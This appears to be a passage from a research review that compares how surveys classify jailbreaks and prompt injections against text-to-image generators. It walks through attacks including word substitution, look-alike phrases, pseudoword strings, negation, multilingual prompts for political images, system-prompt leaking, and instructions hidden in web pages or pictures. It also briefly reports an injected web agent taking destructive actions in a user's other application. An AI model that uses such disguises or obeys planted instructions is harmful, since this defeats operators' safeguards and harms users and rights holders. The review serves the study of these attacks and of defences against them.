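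The formula also assumes that the input has its own toxicity score and that this score matters, but it may not matter when the safeguard is concept removal. Suppose developers alter a model to stop it from generating red balloons, and a user openly asks for one and gets it. The user has beaten the safeguard, but the formula excludes the prompt because its toxicity is 0.9. The formula covers attacks on internal safeguards only if ε is so high that the condition has no effect.

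The formula also omits output filters. If M is just the generator, the best prompt might produce a perfect red balloon that the service then withholds. Treating M as the entire service solves this, because a withheld picture does no harm and would score 0. Yang and colleagues instead list getting past the safety mechanism as a separate condition for success.

Damianakis and Psounis's formula for prompt injection also requires the picture to match what the attacker originally wanted. Liu and colleagues' formula has no such requirement. If an attacker wants a red balloon above a birthday table and gets one tied to a lamp post, the attempt still scores highly under their formula, although the attacker may consider it a failure.

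### Surveys that cover more than forbidden pictures

*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) divides attacks on diffusion models into three groups. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden behaviour in the model before it is used. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular picture, such as a medical scan, was in the training data. In an adversarial attack, the attacker makes a calculated change to something that goes into the model, without altering the model itself. The attacker may change the text prompt, an input picture, or the pictures with which a user trains the model further, for example to teach it to draw a particular dog.

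SneakyPrompt is an adversarial attack on the text prompt in this scheme. It is unusual because it aims to produce forbidden images, which is the main application of only three of the 17 adversarial methods that Truong and colleagues list. At least six are meant to protect pictures. For instance, an artist can add faint changes to a painting so that a model trained on it fails to copy the artist's style. This is an attack on the model, but it gives the artist no forbidden content. The term "adversarial attack" therefore refers to a technique, and many adversarial attacks are not jailbreaks.

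*Responsible Diffusion* (Kang Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) classifies adversarial attacks and jailbreaks separately. The survey has six headings: privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, copyright and truthfulness. It puts adversarial attacks under robustness because they make the model produce incorrect results, and it puts jailbreaks and backdoors under safety because they make the model produce unsafe content. It classifies SneakyPrompt as a jailbreak.

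Wei and colleagues say that jailbreakers usually rely on adversarial inputs, so an attack can belong under both headings. One example is AdvI2I, which uses altered pictures to make an image editor produce sexual content. It has the same aim as SneakyPrompt, but Wei and colleagues discuss it under robustness. They also compare their survey with earlier ones and mark those by Zhang and colleagues and by Truong and colleagues as not covering jailbreaks. Yet both surveys describe SneakyPrompt at some length, one as a "targeted" attack and the other as an "adversarial" attack.

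Some of the six headings cover problems that don't require an attacker. For example, Wei and colleagues' section on truthfulness discusses hallucinations, which are pictures with features that no real example would have. Their table of hallucination research has a column for the attacker's knowledge, although the work it lists is about measuring and detecting hallucinations. The survey is more useful as an overview of what can go wrong with diffusion models than as a classification of attacks.

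### How the attacker finds the prompt

Zhang and colleagues recorded how each attack searched for its prompt, but only as one point of comparison. Later papers often use it as the main division. *RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates search-based attacks, which optimise a sequence of tokens (SneakyPrompt is its example), from LLM-driven attacks, which have a language model write the prompt.

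Yang and colleagues sort attacks into three groups. Gradient-based methods use a model's internals to calculate which changes to make. Black-box search methods, such as SneakyPrompt, use the system's responses to refine a prompt. Semantic manipulation disguises the attacker's meaning, for instance by using a metaphor or splitting a request into harmless parts.

These divisions come from short reviews of earlier work in two papers that present new attacks, and neither paper tests whether its groups are complete or separate. The groups overlap, because a language model can conduct a search, as in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, which Yang and colleagues count as black-box search. The three groups also mix two criteria. Gradient-based methods and black-box search are ways of finding a prompt, and they depend on the attacker's access. Semantic manipulation describes how the finished prompt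 works, and an attacker could find such a prompt by a long search or simply think of it. Mustafa and colleagues classify prompts that people can write with little effort.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) asks what part a diffusion model plays in an attack, since attackers also use such models as tools. Some use the model's gradients, while others only have it render a picture, which they can then show to a different system. The question hardly arises for SneakyPrompt, whose target is the image generator itself. But the survey also compares attacks on five measures that apply more widely:

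- how often the attack succeeds
- whether it transfers to other models
- how many requests it needs
- how improbable its text looks to a language model
- how well it evades defences

Liu and colleagues distinguish between input-level and output-level attacks, and counting the requests makes that distinction more exact. Measuring how improbable the text is accounts for oddness, which Zhang and colleagues' size scale does not.

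### One attack in every scheme

The table puts SneakyPrompt in each of the schemes that has a place for it.

| Question | Scheme | Answer for SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | Zhang and colleagues | Forbidden content ("targeted") |
| What does the attacker know about the model? | Zhang and colleagues | Only its inputs and outputs (black-box) |
| How large is the change to the prompt? | Zhang and colleagues | Word-level |
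| How large is the change, on a two-step scale? | *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* | Token-level |
| Which safeguard must the attack beat? | Zhang and colleagues | External |
| Where does the attacker get information? | Liu and colleagues | Output level |
| What does the attacker alter? | Truong and colleagues | The text prompt |
| What kind of threat is it? | Wei and colleagues | Safety (jailbreak) |
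| How does the attacker find the prompt? | Wang and colleagues | Search |
| How does the attacker find the prompt, or disguise its meaning? | Yang and colleagues | Black-box search |

A single attack can be classified as "output level", "external" and "text prompt" at once. In such an attack, the attacker learns from the outputs, has to get past filters around the model, and changes the words of the request.

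Other attacks resemble SneakyPrompt in some ways and differ in others. PGJ also replaces words and needs no inside access, but Liu and colleagues put it at the input level because it has a language model pick an innocent phrase for something that looks similar. DACA also uses a language model and needs no inside access, but it rewrites the whole prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk has the same aim as SneakyPrompt, but its attacker has full access to the model and tries to defeat concept removal. The schemes are therefore not rival lists, since two attacks can be classified the same way under one scheme and differently under another.

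The questions are separate, but the answer to one can limit the answers to another. For example, a black-box attacker cannot calculate exact gradients for the model under attack, and an attacker who sends only one prompt cannot use reinforcement learning on the results.

Some differences between the surveys are real disagreements, including over what counts as a targeted attack. Zhang and colleagues classify the attack that adds five random characters as untargeted. Truong and colleagues report that its developers also made a targeted version, which removes a chosen object from the picture, such as the dog from a picture of a cat and a dog. Truong and colleagues use "targeted" in its older sense of aiming at a particular result, whereas Zhang and colleagues reserve it for attacks on safeguards.

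The surveys also disagree about how to classify the access that the five-character attack requires. The attacker needs the text encoder but not the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues call this white-box, as do Truong and colleagues, while Wei and colleagues call it gray-box. Liu and colleagues use "gray-box" to mean partial knowledge, such as access to an encoder. Wei and colleagues instead define it as access to the intermediate results of the denoising process but not to the model's parameters. Their label for this attack doesn't fit that definition.

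MMA-Diffusion, an attack that can alter both prompts and pictures, has even more labels. Zhang and colleagues call it white-box, as do Truong and colleagues. Liu and colleagues call it gray-box when it alters a prompt and white-box when it alters a picture, and Wei and colleagues list it as both white-box and black-box. The labels differ partly because an attacker can work out a prompt on an open model, which Zhang and colleagues call a "surrogate", and then send it to a commercial service. The attacker knows everything about the surrogate and nothing about the service, so the label is ambiguous unless researchers specify which model they mean.

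The surveys occasionally contradict each other on facts. Ring-A-Bell, for example, is an attack that tries to bring back a concept that developers have removed from a model. Zhang and colleagues say it uses gradients, while Liu and colleagues say it uses a genetic search, which combines and varies the best prompts found so far and needs no gradients. The original paper should settle this. Yang and colleagues group the attack with semantic manipulation, even though Zhang and colleagues describe its prompts as strings of random words.

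### Kinds of attack and kinds of harm

Lists of harmful content classify pictures by what they show. Zhang and colleagues cite UnsafeDiffusion, a study that found that generators can produce sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and politically sensitive images. SneakyPrompt doesn't fit into any one of these categories, because the program can search for prompts that produce any of them. Similarly, a violent picture may come from a search program, a careful rewording, or a plain request that the safeguards failed to stop.

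Researchers can study attacks without using harmful content. Zhang and colleagues describe three studies that, to spare the audience discomfort, used filters that blocked harmless subjects chosen in advance. The survey gives these attacks the same kinds of label as attacks that seek sexual or violent pictures. A rule against red balloons can therefore also serve as an illustration.

Wei and colleagues' survey combines categories named for a harm, such as "copyright", with categories named for a method, such as "adversarial attack". VA3, an attack that raises the chance of getting a picture that infringes copyright, fits both kinds, so it appears in two parts of the survey. Liu and colleagues classify attacks only by how they work, so VA3 appears once in their scheme, as a generator-level attack.

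The kind of content can still affect whether an attack succeeds, or whether one is needed at all. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers found in 2022 that the image filter supplied with Stable Diffusion looked mainly for sexual content and ignored violence, so users who wanted violent pictures didn't have to get around it. A success rate measured on one subject may therefore not hold for another. Some newer collections of test prompts, such as T2I-RiskyPrompt, sort their prompts by subject. Yang and colleagues took their violent prompts from its "Weapons and Conflicts" category, and those prompts could be used to test any of the attacks in this section.

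## Do language-model jailbreak categories cover attacks made in text prompts?

Many jailbreak categories for language models also cover attacks on text-to-image generators, because the categories describe ways of wording a request and these generators take requests in words. Attackers have obtained forbidden pictures from image services by disguising words, presenting requests as art or education, or writing prompts in other languages. Other categories involve persuading a model, and an image generator may not contain one that can be persuaded. Some attacks fit no jailbreak category well, because they depend on how things look or on how a text encoder represents words.

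The balloon service could be built in two ways. In the first, a word list and a classifier check the prompt, which then goes straight to a text encoder and a diffusion model. In the second, a language model reads the request and either refuses it or writes a new prompt for the generator. The table compares how the main jailbreak categories apply to each version.

| Jailbreak category | Filters and a text encoder only | A language model in front |
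|---|---|---|
| Disguised wording | Applies if the filter misses the meaning and the encoder keeps it | Applies, though the language model may see through the disguise |
| Fictional, artistic or educational framing | Applies, by making the prompt resemble permitted ones | Applies, and the frame can also serve as an excuse |
| Distraction | Applies if extra details hide the forbidden one from a filter | Applies |
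| Translation | Works only if the encoder knows the language | Applies, because the language model can translate |
| Role-play as an unrestricted assistant | No assistant to take the role | Applies |
| Claims of special rights | Nobody to grant them | Applies |
| Appeals to emotion or urgency | No refusal to weaken | Applies |
| Forcing the opening of a reply | No written reply | Applies to the language model's reply |

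If a user tells Stable Diffusion that it is an artist who obeys no rules, the text encoder treats the sentence as part of the description, and the picture may well contain an artist. The sentence can't weaken a refusal, because the generator has no mechanism for refusing. The "competing objectives" that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt identified as a cause of some jailbreaks are also absent, since they arise only in a model trained both to help and to refuse. Their other cause, mismatched generalisation, has a close equivalent in a generator with a prompt filter, because the generator has learned many more ways to describe a balloon than the filter has learned to block.

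Persuasive attacks become possible again when a service puts a language model in front of the image generator, but they achieve less than they do against a chatbot. A chatbot that accepts a role or a forced opening may immediately write the forbidden answer. On the balloon service, the persuaded model only writes a prompt for a red balloon, and any later filter can still block that prompt or withhold the picture.

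### What Villa and colleagues inferred about DALL·E

OpenAI moved from the first design to the second between DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, both of which it has since replaced. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) lists five safeguards in DALL·E 3: refusals by ChatGPT, a blacklist, prompt rewriting, a prompt classifier and an image classifier. OpenAI did not publish how its safeguards fitted together. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) tried to infer this in *Exposing the Guardrails*, partly by timing how long the services took to reject a request.

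Researchers testing DALL·E 2 collected 25 words and names that the service always rejected, then misspelled each one. The service rejected the correct spellings within a quarter of a second but took longer to reject the misspellings. This suggests a quick word list followed by a slower check. The disguised words got past the list, but the second check caught them.

In tests by Villa and colleagues, DALL·E 3 took at least about a second to reject a prompt, and it sometimes accepted a prompt it had previously rejected. Both observations fit a design in which a language model rewrites the prompt before a filter checks it, since rewriting takes time and the model's output varies. Most rejections came within five seconds, but a small cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, when the service would normally have finished a picture, which suggests an output filter. The researchers could not see inside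 the system, and a slow early filter would also explain the minimum rejection time.

They found that the rewriting acted as a safeguard even when the language model did not refuse. They took 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and scored them for harmful content with OpenAI's moderation tool, before and after rewriting. The median score fell by 84%. On the balloon service, the language model might change a request for a red balloon into a request for a "colourful" one. An attacker would then have to stop the model from removing "red" as well as from refusing.

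The language model also exposed the service to attacks that do not apply to a text encoder. Villa and colleagues got the model to reveal what appeared to be its hidden instructions, an attack that Perez and Ribeiro had called prompt leaking. Because a language model can invent such instructions, Villa and colleagues repeated the extraction and compared the results.

Their "negation attack" is harder to classify. It works because the language model correctly interprets the word "not", while the CLIP text encoder largely ignores it. If a user of the balloon service asks for a party with a balloon that is not red, the request doesn't break the rule as the language model interprets it, so the model passes it on. But the encoder responds mainly to "balloon" and "red", so the picture may show a red balloon. Using an open version of CLIP, Villa and colleagues compared the encodings of a prompt naming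 a politician and the same prompt with the word "not" added. Their cosine similarity was about 0.96, where 1 means that the encodings point in the same direction.

The negation attack works because the safeguard understands the sentence correctly and the generator misreads it. In an ordinary jailbreak by disguise, by contrast, the model understands a disguised request that its safety training did not cover. Jailbreak categories don't cover a mismatch between two models because a chatbot normally uses the same model to read the request and write the answer. For the same reason, the attack may matter less for newer image systems in which one model reads the prompt and generates the image.

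### One scheme for chatbots and image generators

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, set out to classify attacks on language models and image generators together. They concentrated on prompts that people can write without technical skill, and called the result a "unified taxonomy". It has five categories for language models:

- fictional role-play or world-building
- impersonating an expert
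- encoding and obfuscation
- gradual escalation over several messages
- implication, where the request emerges only from several sentences taken together

Mustafa and colleagues list only two jailbreak categories for image generators: encoding and obfuscation, and gradual escalation. They explain that attacks on language models and image generators share broad principles, such as misdirection, but that attackers apply them differently.

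Categories with the same name cover rather different attacks. For language models, "encoding" includes ciphers, typing errors and word puzzles, which the model has to decode. For image generators, the 2025 paper uses "encoding" for prompts that present forbidden content as art, fashion photography or an educational poster, none of which needs decoding. The educational poster is closer to "expert impersonation", which presents a request as academic or diagnostic, but the paper uses that category only for language models.

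"Gradual escalation" has a similar problem. For image generators, it includes attacks that add forbidden content a little at a time over several edits, which resemble escalation in a chat. But it also includes programs that keep revising a single prompt until one version gets past the filter. These programs send many requests to find a prompt that works, but that prompt can then be used alone, so the service doesn't need to keep a record of the earlier ones.

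The paper's evidence is also weaker for image generators than for language models. Mustafa and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on seven language models, using 15 forbidden tasks. Hiding the request among harmless ones succeeded on 40% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and on all of them with Mistral, Gemini and Grok 3. Posing as a novelist doing research succeeded on none with Claude Sonnet 4 and on all with Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. The main text concludes that image models "fare even worse", but it shows example pictures for them and gives no success rates.

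### Low-effort attacks and the checks they exploit

The same group reported figures for image generators in its April 2026 study of low-effort attacks. The abstract lists five classes, including "material substitution", in which the prompt describes the forbidden subject as made of a harmless material. On the balloon service, such a prompt might ask for a balloon carved from red marble. The taxonomy section also lists five classes, but it replaces material substitution with encoding and obfuscation. The experiments follow the abstract's list.

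Mustafa and colleagues match the classes in the taxonomy section to the stages of their conceptual pipeline. The table also includes material substitution and shows the lowest and highest success rates they measured on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen.

| Class | What the prompt does | Stage it exploits | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and obfuscation | Alters or replaces forbidden words | Keyword check | Not tested as a class |
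| Artistic and cultural reframing | Presents the content as art or history | Semantic check | 60–69% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | Presents it as science, medicine or a lesson | Semantic check | 50–57% |
| Lifestyle and aesthetic camouflage | Surrounds it with details of fashion or style | Semantic check | 49–54% |
| Ambiguous action substitution | Gives a threatening act or object an innocent explanation | Semantic and image checks | 59–63% |
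| Material substitution | Describes the subject as made of something harmless | None given | 69–74% |

The most successful class therefore has no stage assigned to it. The other assignments are reasonable guesses, but the experiments do not test them. To show that artistic framing gets past the semantic check, someone would have to switch that check off or record which check rejected each failed prompt. The companies don't let outsiders do either. The pipeline in the 2026 study also has no stage for rewriting prompts, where a user's excuse might influence a language model. The group's 2025 paper included such a stage, and Villa and colleagues found evidence of one in DALL·E 3.

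The percentages for the four services also need some caution. Mustafa and colleagues say they made 150 attempts with each class, but four of the 20 published rates don't match a whole number of successes out of 150. For example, 73.67% would be 110.5 successes. Either some tests used a different number of attempts or the table contains errors.

The study compared its classes with automated attacks on Stable Diffusion (version 1.4 according to the text, 1.5 according to the results table). Three image checkers judged the results. The study's headline success rate, 74.47%, is for material substitution with one of the checkers, counting a prompt as successful if at least one of four pictures succeeded. Averaged over all three checkers, material substitution scored 71.50%, compared with 86.56% for PLA-T5, the best automated attack, and 37.89% for SneakyPrompt. With only one picture per prompt,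 material substitution fell to about 52% and PLA-T5 to about 66%.

The printed averages for the study's own classes do not match the figures they summarise. For lifestyle camouflage, the three results average 45.5%, but the table lists 35.54%. The error for material substitution is about 0.1 percentage points, too small to affect the comparison with PLA-T5.

A more serious limitation is that one of the three checkers, the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion, is old. It ignored violence and, according to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), compared each picture with just 17 fixed concepts. Mustafa and colleagues used prompts about both nudity and violence, so some of their attempts may have faced a checker that did not screen for the content they requested. The results on the four commercial services are better evidence that simple rewording still worked in 2026. However,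 they predate OpenAI's description of the reasoning model that checks requests and pictures in Images 2.5, so they do not show how well the same prompts would work against it.

An artistic or educational frame becomes part of the image a generator produces. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions as part of a story, a reader can discard the story and keep the instructions, but a red balloon requested on a museum poster appears as part of the poster. The attack has succeeded if the operator bans every red balloon, though the poster may be useless to an attacker who wanted a convincing photograph of a balloon at a party.

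### Phrases that look like the forbidden thing

A marble balloon is still meant to be a balloon, but the attack in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the forbidden thing with something else that looks like it. On the balloon service, a user might ask for a giant cherry on a long stalk above the birthday table. "Cherry" does not mean "balloon", so the prompt should pass both a word list and a check for similar meanings, yet the picture could pass for one of a red balloon.

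Huang and colleagues state two conditions for the replacement phrase:

Sim(P(δ), P(θ)) ≈ 1 and Sim(S(δ), S(θ)) ≪ 1

Here δ is the forbidden word and θ is its replacement. P is how each one looks to people, S is what each one means, and Sim is a similarity of at most 1. The two things must look almost the same, but the words must have very different meanings. A synonym for "balloon" meets the first condition but fails the second. Huang and colleagues ask a language model to suggest the phrases from what it has learned about shapes and colours, without calculating these similarities.

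This kind of substitution has no real equivalent in a text conversation. When an attacker disguises a word in a chatbot prompt, the chatbot must recover the hidden meaning, or its answer will be about the wrong thing, such as cherries instead of balloons. An image generator can draw the cherries exactly as asked, and the attack still works because a person looking at the picture mistakes them for balloons. Blocking the phrase is a poor remedy because most people who use it want an ordinary picture of cherries.

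In practice the attack is less distinct than its definition suggests. Many of the replacements that Huang and colleagues show are milder words for the same act, so they belong with the euphemisms that people also use on chatbots. Abstract words are especially hard to replace with something that looks similar, since an act such as stealing has no single shape or colour to imitate.

They tested the method on six image generators. Its success rate averaged 91.5% on a set of 100 prompts, but they counted a prompt as successful if it got past the detector, whatever the picture showed. A separate score measured how closely the picture matched the original request. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) had already criticised text-based attacks for concentrating on getting past filters and neglecting the picture. In Huang and colleagues' tests on SDXL, an open successor to Stable Diffusion, all five attacks they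 compared scored 100%. The filtering on SDXL evidently did little, so the attacks can't be ranked from that result.

In Huang and colleagues' larger test of 1,000 prompts, the method's success varied by subject. On DALL·E 3, it got 98% of prompts about illegal acts past the detector, but only 60.5% of the sexual ones. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge all the prompts, and it missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewritten versions. A language model used as a filter therefore still recognised more than half of the disguised prompts, which a list of banned words could hardly have done.

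### Strings that mean nothing to a reader

*Reason2Attack* (2025) divides attacks on image generators into those that use "pseudowords" and those that have a language model write a fluent prompt. A pseudoword is a string of characters with no meaning to a reader. It works because the text encoder happens to represent it with numbers close to those for a forbidden phrase. Prompts that people write themselves, like the ones Mustafa and colleagues tested, fit neither group.

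An attacker can search automatically for a string x whose encoding E(x) is as close as possible to E(p), the encoding of a forbidden prompt p. On the balloon service, x would look like a typing error and would not match the word list, but the diffusion model would receive almost the same numbers as for "red balloon". The string is an adversarial perturbation because it changes the result without stating a readable request.

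Meaningless strings also work against language models, but there the attacker usually writes the forbidden request in plain words and adds a string that makes the model less likely to refuse. Against a text encoder, the string can replace the request itself by standing for the thing to be drawn. Both are adversarial perturbations, but a scheme that records only "gibberish in the prompt" would miss this difference.

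A language model in front of the generator should make pseudowords less useful, because it may correct or drop a string it can't interpret. The results from Huang and colleagues only partly support this. SneakyPrompt got past the detector 47% of the time on DALL·E 2 and 24% on DALL·E 3, while MMA-Diffusion, which also produces unnatural prompts, succeeded 59% of the time on both. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, and the two services differed in other ways.

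### Translation and political pictures

Translation is the clearest example of how a language model placed in front of an image generator can help an attacker. A text encoder trained mainly on English captions may capture little of a Yiddish prompt's meaning, but DALL·E 3's language model could translate the prompt into English for the generator. Because of mismatched generalisation, the language model may also be less likely to refuse or soften a request in a language with little training data.

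Villa and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 with 42 harmful prompts in 27 languages, each with three different openings, for a total of 3,402 requests. It accepted noticeably more of them in some languages that are rare on the web. Yiddish prompts produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as English ones, and Maori prompts more than 1.4 times as many. Other rare languages did not help the attacker in this way.

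Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *PC²*, combined several languages in one prompt to obtain political images. They wrote 240 prompts for misleading pictures of 36 public figures, about half with a controversial object or gesture and half with a controversial slogan. In November 2025, they tested the prompts in ChatGPT with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all used the same image generator. The services blocked every prompt in its original form.

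Their attack replaces the names of people and symbols with descriptions that still identify them, and puts different parts of the prompt in different languages. It favours languages with little connection to the political subject. In Giarrusso and colleagues' terms, this combines obfuscation with cognitive overload, because the model has to piece together the prompt's meaning. Both families come from work on chatbots, and they apply here because a language model reads the prompt.

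The attack succeeded with 86.25% of the prompts on GPT-4o, 68.33% on GPT-5 and 76.25% on GPT-5.1. Choi and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the service produced a picture that kept the controversial meaning and showed the intended person recognisably. Five people judged the pictures after practising on a shared set, where they agreed closely. ChatGPT sometimes offered several interpretations, and the researchers then sent a second message telling it to choose one and continue. They also adjusted the choice of languages for each model, so these success rates are for a tuned attack.

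Translation alone does not explain these results. When Choi and colleagues kept the descriptions but picked languages at random, the success rates were only 27.92%, 25.42% and 31.67%. The attack also did not depend on languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. Haitian Creole and Thai appeared most often in the successful prompts, but Danish and Hungarian, which GPT-4o translated almost perfectly, also appeared often. Lao, which it translated poorly, did not appear at all. For the attack to work, a language has to make the request harder for the safeguards to detect while leaving the generator enough information to draw the image.

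Choi and colleagues also tested their 121 prompts about objects and gestures with the look-alike method of Huang and colleagues. On GPT-4o, the method succeeded with 4.96% of the prompts, compared with 87.60% for the multilingual attack. The original paper reported 91.5% for the look-alike method, but Choi and colleagues used different subjects and a newer service, and they required the picture to keep its political meaning. Look-alikes often fail that requirement. For example, replacing a flag with a harmless cloth of similar colours removes the meaning the attacker wanted. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that image services became almost immune to look-alikes.

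Choi and colleagues also tested defences. Translating each prompt back into a single relevant language reduced the attack's success rate to between 14% and 18%, so mixing languages accounted for much of the effect. The other prompts still worked because they described people and symbols without naming them. Adding a check on the finished image lowered the rate on GPT-4o to 11%.

That check needed specific instructions. LlavaGuard, an open filter that uses a model that reads text and images, flagged only 33 of 207 political pictures made with the attack. When Choi and colleagues gave it a written policy on such pictures, it flagged 99 of them and one of 207 harmless pictures of politicians.

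## When is an attack on an image generator a prompt injection?

Choi and colleagues sent ChatGPT multilingual prompts that described forbidden pictures in a way its safeguards failed to recognise. ChatGPT also has a hidden system prompt, so someone who knew only that the attack had worked might call it a jailbreak, a prompt injection or both. One way to decide is to ask whose instruction the attack overrides. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as an injection only if it overrides the operator's system prompt or the user's request, using text that the model treats as more authoritative than it is. Whether the attack on the balloon service meets that test depends on what kind of system the service runs.

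### A bare diffusion model

Suppose a user runs Stable Diffusion on its own, types an indirect description of a red balloon, and gets a red balloon. The model has followed the only instruction in the system, which is the user's prompt. That prompt doesn't override an operator's rules or anyone else's request, so it isn't a prompt injection.

A user who gets past a word list or concept removal has carried out a jailbreak but has not overridden an instruction, because neither safeguard is an instruction that the model reads.

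The answer is less clear when the operator adds its own words to the prompt. Some image services retrieve reference pictures before they generate an image, and *ImageSentinel* (2025) gives the templates that such systems wrap around a user's prompt. One template, for an open diffusion model, is an instruction to draw what the user wants "according to" a retrieved picture. The model then receives the operator's words and the user's as one text, as in the early applications for which Willison coined the term "prompt injection".

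Suppose the balloon service puts the words "a party with blue balloons" in front of every prompt, and a user writes so much about red that the balloons come out red. The user's text has overridden the operator's, as it would in a prompt injection. But "injection" doesn't fit well here, because the text encoder blends both texts into a single description instead of following one and disregarding the other.

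### A chatbot with an image tool

Suppose a service runs a chatbot that can call an image tool, and its system prompt forbids pictures of red balloons. A user sends a message disguised as an update from the operator lifting the ban, and the chatbot draws a red balloon. This is a direct prompt injection, because the user's text overrides the operator's rule. It is also a jailbreak, because the user wanted a picture the service is meant to refuse.

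A user can get a similar picture by asking for a giant cherry on a long stalk. The chatbot applies the operator's rule, finds no balloon in the request, and calls the tool. The picture may break the rule, but asking for a cherry requires only a user's ordinary authority, so the attack is a jailbreak and not an injection. Most of the text-prompt attacks that researchers have tested on image services are of this type, since they disguise the request and leave the rule in place.

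An injection can also succeed without producing a forbidden picture. Willison reported that one user's prompt to Nano Banana, the image model that Google released in August 2025, "appears to leak" parts of its system prompt. The model returned a picture of fridge magnets spelling out guidelines for image generation, so a service that searched only its written replies for leaked instructions would have missed them. The model may have invented the text, but if it was genuine, this was prompt leaking, which Damianakis and Psounis count as an injection that breaks only the application's rules.

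### An editor with a stranger's picture

The user is the attacker in the chatbot case, but may be the victim when using an image editor. Suppose a user finds a picture of a birthday party online and asks the balloon service's editor to brighten it. A stranger has added an instruction to the picture, in small writing along the edge of the tablecloth, to put in a red balloon. If the balloon appears, this is an indirect injection, because someone with no authority over the editor has changed what it did for the user. If the user had added the writing, it would be the user's own request in another form, which *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) treats as a jailbreak.

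*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) sets strict conditions for an injection through a picture. The user must have given the system an explicit task, and the attacker may change only the picture. The attack succeeds if the system carries out a distinct task of the attacker's choosing instead of merely completing the user's. The paper is about agents that reply in words or operate software, but the conditions are also useful for image editors. If a user uploads a picture without any request, an editor that follows the writing in it may only be guessing what the user wants. Brightening a picture and adding a balloon are clearly different tasks, but if the user had asked the editor to make the party more festive, a balloon would have been a reasonable addition, and the result alone would not show whether the writing had any effect.

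### An agent that reads before it draws

Some image systems now do research before drawing. In *ToolArtist* (2026), the system prompt tells the model to search the web for facts and reference pictures, condense them into a description, and pass the description to a drawing tool, optionally with some of the pictures. The model then reviews the result and can change the prompt or the reference pictures and draw again. Anyone who can edit a page that the model reads may be able to attack the system through that page.

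Suppose a user asks an agent like this for a poster of a village fair. The agent opens the fair's website, where somebody has hidden an instruction to include a red balloon in any picture. If the agent obeys, the hidden instruction overrides the user's request and, on the balloon service, the operator's rule.

*Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated something close to this. Instructions on one web page made ChatGPT create an image with DALL·E, and instructions on another made it draw a picture based on what it had stored about the user in its memory. Embrace The Red explained that the website's text, the user's text and the system prompt all sat within the same trust boundary, so ChatGPT did not separate the page's text from instructions by people entitled to give them. OpenAI had already added protections to the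 browsing tool, but small changes to the wording got around them.

OpenAI has since replaced DALL·E, so the demonstration does not show how ChatGPT would respond today. The test was also easy because the user only pasted a web address. *Repeat-After-Me* would require the page's instructions to compete with a task, and the user had given none.

A web page can also change a picture without containing any instructions. The fair's website might falsely state that the village decorates its streets with red balloons every year. An agent that draws them is trying to do what the user asked but has the facts wrong. Researchers usually call this poisoning. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines agents that search the web repeatedly before they answer a question. The same few pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia kept appearing in the search results however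 the agent phrased its query, so a single planted comment could influence the answers to a group of related questions. *Vis-Poison* (2026) examines poisoning through pictures. The attacker edits a reference picture so that it supports a wrong answer to a question, for instance by changing the words on a sign, but may not add captions or floating text. Both papers are about systems that answer questions, but an agent that looks things up before drawing depends on the same kind of material.

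*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes injection from poisoning by authority. Whoever writes a web page has the authority to decide what it contains, but not to redefine the user's task or determine how the agent behaves. An order on the page is an injection because it exceeds that authority, while a false statement is poisoning because it abuses it.

Reference pictures make this harder to apply. When a service tells its generator to draw "according to" a retrieved picture, it deliberately lets the picture influence the result. Whoever made the picture can then influence what the user gets, even though nobody authorized them to give instructions.

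### Any hostile input as injection

Many people use "prompt injection" far more loosely, for any input crafted to make a model do what it shouldn't. OWASP's definition is close to this broad usage, which suits an operator who has to deal with hostile inputs whatever their structure.

Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, keeps a database of published attacks on language models and related systems. Its entry *Automated T2I Jailbreak* describes an attack in which a program writes detailed descriptions of copyrighted pictures, avoiding words that a filter would catch, so that an image service reproduces the pictures. ChatGPT blocked 84% of simple prompts for such pictures but produced copyrighted content in 76% of cases under the attack. These results date from May 2024, and Promptfoo says it has no record of an independent reproduction.

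The titles of the entry and the research paper it summarises both call this a jailbreak, but Promptfoo describes the method as "automated prompt injection attacks". On the narrower definition, that description fits only if the prompts overrode a rule in ChatGPT's system prompt. But a prompt that describes a picture without naming it gets the system to overlook what the user is asking for, as the request for a giant cherry does.

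The same catalogue contains Promptfoo's *Adaptive Web Agent Prompt Injection*. In one of its examples, a user tells a web agent to look at a classified advertisement, and a reply to it contains a disguised instruction. The agent abandons the user's task and takes destructive actions in another application the user is logged in to.

Both entries use the term "prompt injection", but the user is the attacker in the copyright entry and the victim in the web agent entry. In the copyright attack, the user gets the picture they wanted, the copyright owner is harmed, and the service may be legally liable. In the web agent attack, a stranger harms the user, and the agent's operator may not have broken any rule of its own. Suspending the account that sent the request would therefore stop the attacker in the first case but punish the victim in the second. Promptfoo lists the ability to influence "untrusted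 model inputs or connected content" as a requirement for the copyright attack, although the attacker needs only the prompt.

### Users who carry out an attack unknowingly

The term "jailbreak" can be just as unclear about who the attacker is. In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) describe what they call a hijacking attack, in which innocent people do the jailbreaking. It targets services that use an IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a diffusion model take a picture as part of the prompt. People use it to imitate the style of a painting, for example, and often download the painting from the web.

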